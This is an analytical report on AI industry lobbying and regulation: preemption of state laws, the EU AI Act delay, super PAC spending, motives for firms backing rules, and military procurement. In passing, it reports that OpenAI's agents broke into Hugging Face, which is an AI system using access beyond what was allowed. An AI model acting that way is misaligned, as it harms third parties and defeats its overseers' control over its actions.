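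The sponsors then narrowed it. Their FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, this restriction is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill would not affect general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, or protections for children.

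In exchange, developers would face heavier duties than most state laws impose. The bill would require companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. That body could request internal records at any time. The July bill would therefore cap regulation of the largest developers at a strict level, which makes it a poor example of deregulation.

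On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version that changes the ceiling into a floor. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

### The patchwork argument

The industry's main argument for preemption is that fifty states will produce fifty different sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. At a panel on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave an example of a real conflict. Some laws require online services to verify their users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do so. Keith also reports Schruers's concern that states could define AI products differently.

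This argument is good where two laws can't both be obeyed, but much weaker for frontier safety laws. The failed Utah bill used the same size thresholds as the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and all four apply their heaviest duties only to the largest companies. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest. For example, a company that reports every incident to both New York and California by New York's deadline also meets California's longer one. It may still have to file similar reports in slightly different formats, but the extra cost is small for such a large company.

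CCIA's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion looks doubtful. It includes $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of what the country produces, so that revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output by 2035. For the estimate to be right, state AI laws would have to reduce total US output over the period by close to 1 percent.

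They might do so if states passed many strict laws on ordinary business uses of AI. But the association's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the estimate in November 2025, when Congress was discussing much broader preemption. The FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Requiring OpenAI to report incidents to New York State within three days is unlikely to make a bank delay using a chatbot. The $600 billion estimate is therefore a poor guide to what this bill would save. It also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out most of the harm that state laws might prevent.

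State lawmakers reply that they are already coordinating. Fiefia co-chairs a national task force on state AI policy with a Democrat from Vermont, and he told an interviewer in 2025 that they were working together because of concern about a patchwork. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, said at the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then settle direct conflicts under the ordinary rule that federal law prevails.

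Butler's proposal is awkward for the industry, which objects to a patchwork of state laws, because a strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a weak one would. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the goal is a consistent national approach. If so, CCIA should prefer a strict ceiling to the present mixture of state laws. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, though its absence is weak evidence of opposition.

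### Delay in the European Union

The European Union already has a single AI law for its whole market, which American companies say they want, but companies there still asked for relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They objected partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

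The Commission refused at first, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay for high-risk systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The change came into force in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, most high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, 12 months later. Legislators also used the package to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

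Frontier developers gained less than businesses that sell or use AI in high-risk areas. Duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines followed as planned. Delaying the rules until standards are ready is easy to defend, since companies would otherwise spend money guessing what the law requires. Even so, the European case shows that the industry still objects to uniform rules, because companies also care about how much the rules demand and how soon.

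### Election money

In the United States, companies and their executives can also try to change who writes the rules, mainly by funding super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Their model is Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to campaign against its opponents and support its allies in both parties.

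Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, copied this closely. Its donors give to a central committee, which passes money to Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A related non-profit can run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors. The network favours a light national framework over state rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the network's funding at $125 million, mostly from a few people. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million together. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donations don't establish what OpenAI wanted.

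Meta set up its own group, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to fight state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Its main organisation, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Frontier developers and their executives therefore paid for much of the campaign on both sides.

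| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The spending figures and results come from an NDTV Profit report published just after the election. Both networks spent less than Fairshake's $166 million and far less than the $445 million Elon Musk put into the election.

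The advertisements often had little to do with AI. One of Leading the Future's first, for the Texas Republican Chris Gober, called him a "Trump conservative" and mentioned American technology investment but not AI. A group can help elect a friendly legislator without persuading voters about its own issue.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had led the RAISE Act through the New York Assembly. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, so the Democratic primary would decide the winner. Bores, a computer scientist, campaigned on AI safety. He wanted mandatory reporting and independent testing for frontier models, and later proposed taxing AI to compensate workers who lost their jobs.

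The network started advertising against him in December 2025, the month Hochul signed his weakened bill, and spent more than $8 million in total. Some of the advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir and for taking money from its employees. Groups that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much to help him, including $15 million from Public First. AI groups on both sides spent more than $27 million combined.

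Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, Hochul's former policy director, by about 39 percent of the vote to 34 or 35 percent. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* cautions against giving the AI industry all the credit. Bores was always the underdog. Lasher had the support of Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the district's long-serving congressman, along with at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Including Bloomberg's money, outside spending for and against Bores was roughly equal. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known.

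Lasher's win was not clearly good for the industry either. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future also lost some support over the campaign. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again.

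A campaign like this can still succeed by frightening other politicians. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and he lost. A legislator who saw this may decide that an AI safety bill isn't worth the risk, and that decision wouldn't show up in any election result. But in November 2026, Brown won a Senate seat after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres.

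### What the November results show

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, mainly because it picked safer seats. A group that backs 40 candidates, each with a 95 percent chance of winning, should expect 38 victories even if its advertisements change nobody's mind. Close races are a better test, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, found that most of the network's candidates in those races lost. One of the losers was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on her race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

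These losses don't prove that industry money hurts a candidate. Democrats did well across the country, and Republicans whom Public First's network supported also lost. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

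Both networks concentrated on primaries, where money probably had more influence because fewer people vote and many candidates are unknown. An analysis by *The Intercept*, which HR NEWS summarised shortly before the election, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary in Illinois and $1.4 million on four Republicans in Texas, all of whom won or reached a runoff. Nobody knows how many of these candidates would have won without that money.

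Winning candidates don't always support the policies their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, called for federal "guardrails" after his victory. The spending may still help lobbyists get meetings with such politicians.

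With help from Public First, two of the industry's old opponents won seats in the new House: Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law.

### What the industry won and lost

The industry's clearest victories were over the content of laws. It helped to stop SB 1047, and New York's RAISE Act became law in a weaker form. The European delay and the changes in Colorado also substantially benefit companies that sell or use AI for decisions about jobs and credit. In most of these cases, public debate had produced a stricter rule before an official with the final say, or a legislature threatened with a lawsuit, changed it.

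The industry has so far lost on federal preemption. Republicans didn't pass a statute that blocked state laws and put little in their place while they held Congress and the White House, which was its best chance. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments, so more state laws are likely. Fiefia, who unseated a state senator in June, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill.

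The rewritten FRONTIER Act would leave developers worse off than having no federal law, because they would take on new federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state rules. Under the July version, a developer could already be fined up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an order from the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model. Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. A company that supported the July bill because it would override the states has little reason to support the revision.

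The industry's opponents still can't pass a federal AI law without Republican votes. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must find at least four Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler didn't expect one to be signed in that time. Until Congress acts, developers won't be subject to the proposed federal power to suspend their models, but they must still follow the state laws they wanted Congress to override.

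## Why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation

Some of the companies that resist regulation also ask for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the federal government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. On 9 September OpenAI called for binding national safety rules. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. Both companies may sincerely want safer AI, and they may also expect to profit from the rules. Economists have described several ways a company can profit from regulation.

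### Four motives

A rule that costs a company money can still raise its profits if it costs competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). When rivals' costs go up, they charge more or sell less, and the market price rises. The company gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. A company with this motive can be expected to favour rules that impose high fixed costs and to oppose exemptions for small firms.

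George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, the shaping of a rule or regulator to serve the industry it governs. Stigler argued that an industry can get things from the state that it can't get alone, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. Companies organise to win these benefits because each gains a lot, while each voter loses too little to organise against them. If Stigler is right, companies will ask for licences that newcomers struggle to obtain, and for a regulator that depends on them for staff and information. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss later argued that industry influence alone doesn't prove capture, and that a critic must also show that the industry deliberately moved the rule away from the public interest, whether by weakening it or by adding barriers to competitors.

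A company may also back a mild rule to avoid a strict one. A company with this motive would probably announce its support when a tougher bill looks likely to pass, and would want the mild rule to preempt anything stronger.

Finally, a company may want to do safety work that it can't afford unless its competitors do it too. This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where a binding rule leaves both players better off. Such a company would probably already be doing much of the work, accept enforcement against itself, and care most that the rule covers its closest rivals. This motive is hard to distinguish from the wish to raise rivals' costs, because a rule requiring what a company already does costs it very little.

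Self-interested supporters of regulation often have sincere allies. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed legal competition for a day. The bootleggers needed the Baptists, since no politician could campaign for higher bootlegging profits. The two groups would disagree about enforcement, however, so a law's enforcement clauses are a good place to look for a company's motives.

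### What a revenue threshold changes

Suppose a market has one large AI company with $20 billion in annual revenue and ten small ones with $200 million each, and all of them keep a tenth of their revenue as profit. A new rule costs every company $25 million a year. That is 0.125 percent of the large company's revenue but 12.5 percent of each small company's, which turns a $20 million profit into a $5 million loss, and all ten leave the market. If half of their business moves to the large company, it gains $1 billion in sales and $100 million in profit, four times what the rule costs it.

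If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small companies stay and the large one simply pays.

| Annual profit | No rule | Rule for everyone | Rule above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $2,000 million | $2,075 million | $1,975 million |
| Each small company | $20 million | Leaves the market | $20 million |

With the threshold, the large company can no longer profit by driving out small firms. It could still gain an advantage over another large company that is further behind on safety. The threshold also discourages growth. A company with $490 million in revenue makes a $49 million profit, but once its revenue passes $500 million, it needs $740 million to make the same profit.

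The $25 million is invented. AEI's highest estimate of hours implies a much lower cost for New York's law, about $1.1 million. That would take about a twentieth of each small company's profit and is unlikely to put it out of business.

### Anthropic and SB 53

Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September 2025, writing that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. It argued that without a duty to disclose, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete. This argument for binding competitors fits the facts reasonably well, since Anthropic already published a safety framework and test results, and the law put the same duties on OpenAI, Google and Meta.

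The facts are also consistent with companies preferring mild rules. An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to address opponents' concerns. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that in other states, too, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Anthropic gave up little by endorsing a law of this kind.

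Amodei gives a different reason for preferring disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence needed to write better rules later. This argument suits a company, since disclosure is also among the cheapest forms of regulation. But Anthropic did ask for stricter regulation once it thought there was enough evidence. Its June 2026 proposal would require outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. It would also let the government block a model that failed.

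A company that wanted only mild rules would have little reason to propose a power to block releases. But proposing it was fairly low-risk while Congress was unlikely to pass it. Amodei also wants the power limited to the four risks and protected against political favouritism. Anthropic had its own reasons to want that protection after its quarrel with the Pentagon.

The thresholds in Anthropic's proposal are poor evidence that it wanted to burden small rivals. In July 2025 it suggested covering developers with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Anthropic (2026) raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which exempts more of its competitors. It still covered any laboratory that spent $1 billion a year on research, even if the laboratory had no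 products.

### OpenAI and the California audit bills

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful models. Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the leading AI companies had moved from begging for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. In May 2026 Axios (2026) paraphrased OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying that AI companies need light regulation and government contracts. Four months later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned.

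Lehane attributes the change to a jump in what models can do, but the timing also fits other explanations. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares, and investors may prefer a known rule to an unknown one. With several serious proposals in Congress, OpenAI also had more to gain from helping to write the rules than from opposing them.

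OpenAI endorsed four California bills the same day. NDTV reported that the company had previously lobbied against some of them, while Lehane wrote only that it had not endorsed some of them before. Two of the four concern audits. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic backed both audit bills.

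These endorsements are weak evidence that the companies are willing to accept regulation. Under SB 813's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* confirms that the mandatory duties in AB 1405 fall on the auditors. OpenAI's endorsement also came after the legislature had passed both bills, on the day Governor Newsom signed them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the registered supporters listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July.

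A developer might support SB 813 to gain protection in court. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version as a "certification shield" that would give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. By May 2025, the bill would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, though a plaintiff could try to rebut this, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. OpenAI endorsed the bill after most of this protection had been removed, which counts against the theory that it wanted a shield, although an audit may still help a defendant.

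Regulatory capture is a more plausible worry. Under SB 813 a developer may pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient. Engineers from competing AI companies must also sit on the working groups that advise the state on procedures and standards. They know the technology best, but they also have the most to gain from an easy test. BSA, a software trade group, complained in August 2026 that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for auditors.

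The bill's early supporters look a little like Yandle's coalition. They included child-safety and AI safety groups, along with Eticas, which sells audits of AI systems. Auditors may gain more from these laws than any developer would.

### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the Baptists were people sincerely worried about AI, and that the bootleggers were AI executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel protected from start-ups and open models, which anyone can download and modify. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation the next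 month, saying the aim was to regulate open models out of existence.

Anthropic and OpenAI reply that the rules they support exempt small companies. Anthropic's Amodei pointed out in October 2025 that SB 53's main duties applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. OpenAI's Lehane writes that federal rules should cover a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

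This is a good answer on compliance costs, but it doesn't fully answer the makers of open models. Anthropic's proposal would let the government reverse a release as well as block one. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Developers of open models would therefore face a risk that closed developers don't, and a revenue threshold wouldn't exempt a large company such as Meta. Supporters of the rule can reply that the different treatment is justified because a harmful model does more damage if nobody can withdraw it. Whether that justifies the rule depends on how dangerous the model is. If the duty to withdraw models applied to systems far behind the frontier, that would be good evidence for the critics.

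### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's change of position on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the best-known case of a company coming to accept limits on its own product. CFCs were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market, replied that the theory was unproven but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health.

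The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont helped found an industry alliance against further limits in 1980, and around that time it cut back its research on substitutes. In September 1986, it announced support for an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify stopping production. Later that month, days after a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already declining, the company announced that it would phase CFCs out.

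Historians disagree about why DuPont supported restrictions on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), emphasise profit. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, and DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes at several times the price. Customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal, so DuPont needed regulation to create the market. Some European producers suspected this motive at the time, as Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy*.

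Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) reports that most of the serious work on substitutes followed the threat of regulation, which casts doubt on the idea that substitutes ready for sale drove the change. In 1986 DuPont also faced the possibility that the United States would act alone and restrict American producers but not European ones, so an international limit was better for the company than a national one.

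The dates support Parson on the first change. A company counting on a ban is unlikely to have asked for a modest limit in 1986 and then refused to stop production in early March 1988. New scientific evidence and concern for the company's reputation plausibly explain the phase-out announcement, and the expected profits from substitutes made it easier. The treaty was worth having even if DuPont, its largest corporate supporter, wanted it for the money. A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 found the ozone layer on course to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

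AI developers have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. The closest would be a model that has already passed a required test when a rival's has not.

### How to tell the motives apart

Outsiders can judge a company's calls for regulation by whether it supports binding duties on itself, since they can't observe its reasons. Both developers do fairly well on this test. Each supported Illinois's SB 315 even though it requires annual audits, while TechNet opposed it. Anthropic went further and proposed that the government be able to block its releases. Lehane wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but he does not list a power to block releases among the federal rules he asks for.

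The amendments a company seeks reveal more than its endorsement, because they show which clauses it wants to change. Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, then wanted SB 53 to require more detail about safety tests. OpenAI's Chris Lehane counts SB 53 among the laws the company has supported. But in August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, he asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed up to the European Union's code of practice or a federal testing agreement. This would have reduced duplication, but also given OpenAI a way to avoid California's own requirements.

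TechNet signed a letter against AB 1405, complaining that AI auditors had no comprehensive standards. In 2026 it opposed SB 813, which would have created such standards, saying they would add to the patchwork of state rules. Both complaints may be sincere, but since TechNet opposed the standards it had said were missing, it probably doesn't want the audits.

The remaining way to check whether a company wants the rules it asks for is to look at its spending, including dues to trade associations that oppose what it endorses in public. Anthropic's donations to Public First match its stated position. OpenAI counts New York's RAISE Act among the laws it supported, yet its president, giving as an individual, was a major donor to the network that campaigned against the act's sponsor. Anthropic's spending shows that it wants the rules it asks for, but a company hoping to raise its rivals' costs would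 spend the same way.

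## Why military suppliers resist constraints

A military supplier that dislikes the Pentagon's rules can rarely sell to another buyer instead, so it usually follows them while asking the Pentagon and Congress to change them. Since 2025 this lobbying has worked well for suppliers, mostly on rules about pricing, contracting and testing.

### A market with one main buyer

The US Department of Defense is the only American customer for missiles and aircraft carriers, a situation economists call a monopsony. It therefore decides what a weapon must do, what records its maker must keep and who may see the classified parts. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Palantir's chief technology officer blamed the monopsony for most of the military's equipment problems (Sankar, 2025). He argued that complicated rules had driven companies with other customers out of the defence market,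 and that the specialists that stayed had become bloated and uncompetitive.

There are also few sellers. In 1993 the Pentagon warned contractors at a dinner, now known as the "Last Supper", that budgets would fall and not all would survive. Sankar counts 51 prime contractors then and five now. By his figures, companies that do little besides defence work received 6 percent of spending on major weapons before the Berlin Wall fell, and receive 86 percent today.

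In most markets, a company that sells a dangerous product loses customers, but a weapon mainly endangers soldiers, who didn't choose it, and foreign civilians, who neither buy it nor vote in American elections. The Pentagon has reasons to protect both groups, since a faulty weapon loses battles and civilian deaths create enemies. But outsiders can rarely check how well it protects them. Toh and Ayoub (2026) report in *The Business of Military AI* that the military keeps its lists of AI systems secret, and that civilians harmed by American operations must rely on an ad hoc system of compensation. They wrote the report for the Brennan Center for Justice, which favours tighter oversight.

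### How the contract decides who pays for a rule

Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses the supplier's approved costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier receives an agreed sum and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. An "other transaction" (OT) agreement falls outside the standard procurement regulations, so the two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the resulting technology.

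Suppose a new rule requires six months of extra testing at a cost of $60 million.

| How the supplier funds the work | Who pays for the tests |
|---|---|
| Cost-plus contract | The government |
| Fixed price agreed before the rule | The supplier, unless it can negotiate a higher price |
| Fixed price agreed after the rule | Mostly the government, through a higher bid |
| OT agreement | Whoever the agreement says |
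| The supplier's own money, before any contract | The supplier's investors, with no guarantee of a sale |

A company with a cost-plus contract has little financial reason to resist the tests, and its fee may even be larger if both sides expected the tests when they set it. But a company that develops a weapon with its own money has a strong reason to resist. Anduril prefers to work this way. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told a House subcommittee that weapons become cheaper and better when companies develop them "on our own dime" (Schimpf 2023, *Statement of Brian Schimpf*).

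Sankar may well be right that cost-plus contracts raise prices. He points out that SpaceX built a rocket for $400 million when NASA had estimated $4 billion. Cost-plus contracts give a supplier little reason to save time or money, but they also make safety work almost free for the supplier, because the government reimburses the cost. If the Pentagon moves away from these contracts, suppliers will probably complain more about testing.

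The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 controls prices by making suppliers certify their cost and pricing data on large contracts that lack adequate competition. If the data are wrong, the government can claim money back. Congress first applied the act to contracts above $100,000, and in 2025 it raised the threshold to $10 million. Adjusted for inflation, the original threshold would be about $1.1 million. A high threshold makes it easier to avoid certification by splitting an order into smaller contracts. Toh and Ayoub report that TransDigm, which makes spare parts, did this on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profit.

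Congress also exempts commercial products, because a company with many customers has to keep its prices competitive. Since the 1990s the exemption has covered military products that are "of a type" sold commercially. The Pentagon has applied it to licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets, and to Anduril's autonomous boats. Other buyers' prices are a poor guide to what such products should cost. Honeywell doubled the price of a Chinook helicopter engine after it became a "commercial item".

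Critics of the 1962 act say its paperwork delays contracts and deters new companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that suppliers collect most of the data anyway and can charge the government for the cost of complying. The act protects taxpayers more than soldiers, so if speed does save lives, it is a better rule to relax than one on testing.

OT agreements avoid the act altogether. Congress's defence act for 2016 let the Pentagon move a successful OT prototype into production without another competition. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them one of two default ways of buying software. As the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Obama, Frank Kendall encouraged some use of them. He also warned of corruption and of badly written contracts that leave a supplier unaccountable, according to the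 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in July 2026. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department didn't know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

### Established primes and venture-backed newcomers

The five primes can tolerate complicated procurement rules because they already employ the accountants and lawyers needed to comply, and cost-plus contracts pay for much of the compliance work. The rules also keep out competitors. Sankar points out that a company needs a classified contract to get a security clearance, but needs a clearance to win a classified contract. The primes benefit from this barrier even if they never asked for it.

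Prime contractors also gain when Congress loosens the rules. They have received most of the money spent through other transaction (OT) agreements, because the legal definition of a "nontraditional" contractor is so broad that they often qualify. They have more to lose from rules that would let the military repair equipment without them. Early in the F-35 fighter programme, the Pentagon left maintenance to Lockheed Martin. That decision has made it harder for the Pentagon to oversee repairs and control their cost.

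Newcomers need to grow quickly. By Toh and Ayoub's count, Anduril's defence revenue rose from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 80 percent a year. Palantir's rose from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million, or about 34 percent a year. Both are still small next to Lockheed Martin's $76 billion, but investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in early 2026, about 66 times its defence revenue. The multiple of its total revenue would be somewhat lower, since Anduril has other customers, but the valuation still depends mostly on sales the company hasn't made yet.

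Delay is very expensive for Anduril's owners. If a rule delayed all its future profits by a year, and investors wanted a 15 percent annual return, the company would be worth about 13 percent less, a loss of $7.8 billion. Under the same rule, Lockheed Martin's shareholders would lose a smaller share of their company's value, because more of it comes from programmes already in production.

Newcomers don't oppose every procurement rule. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army under a law that requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before developing its own, and later won a contract. Sankar calls that requirement "the most violated law in the land". It is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an OT award in court, so a start-up today might not be able to sue as Palantir did.

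Palantir is also becoming an incumbent. It calls itself the first software prime contractor, according to Defense One's *Eighteen ways Palantir wants the Pentagon to change* (2024). In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The smaller defence companies Saildrone and Shield AI depend on Palantir for important components. If Palantir comes to dominate military software, it may see more value in rules that newcomers struggle to meet.

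### Lobbying and movement of staff

The prime contractors still spend more on lobbying, but the newcomers spend far more relative to their defence sales. The lobbying totals and revenues below come from Toh and Ayoub.

| | Lobbying, 2025 | Change since 2020 | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | Slightly lower | $76 billion | $0.15 |
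| RTX | $10.6 million | Slightly lower | $35 billion | $0.30 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | About double | $903 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | About triple | $912 million | $1.86 |

The last column makes Palantir look more aggressive than it is, because the company also has large civilian businesses to lobby for. Small companies also tend to spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, since a meeting with a senator takes about the same work whatever the size of the contract.

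The Bulletin examined nine AI companies, each chosen because it had recently won an award from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their combined spending on defence lobbying rose nearly 12-fold, from about $650,000 a decade ago to $7.7 million in the latest count. Donations from the companies and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy rose by about 60 percent between 2022 and 2024. The Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion for its work with the companies in the last fiscal year.

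These figures show that the industry is much more active in Washington, but they can't show that lobbying won the contracts. The Bulletin picked companies that had already succeeded, so companies that lobbied and got nothing are missing. Some of the nine barely existed ten years ago, which makes a steep rise almost inevitable.

Lobbying totals combine opposition to rules with requests for money. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls tied its AI lobbying to uncrewed vessels, while Honeywell linked AI funding to the 2026 defence budget. A company may also lobby to keep a restriction. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on defence procurement and acceptable-use policy in early 2026, during its dispute with the Pentagon.

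There is much more direct evidence that suppliers resist procurement rules. In 2023, Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should be more comfortable using OT agreements, and an industry coalition wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee asking for the same. On testing, industry leaders have urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software.

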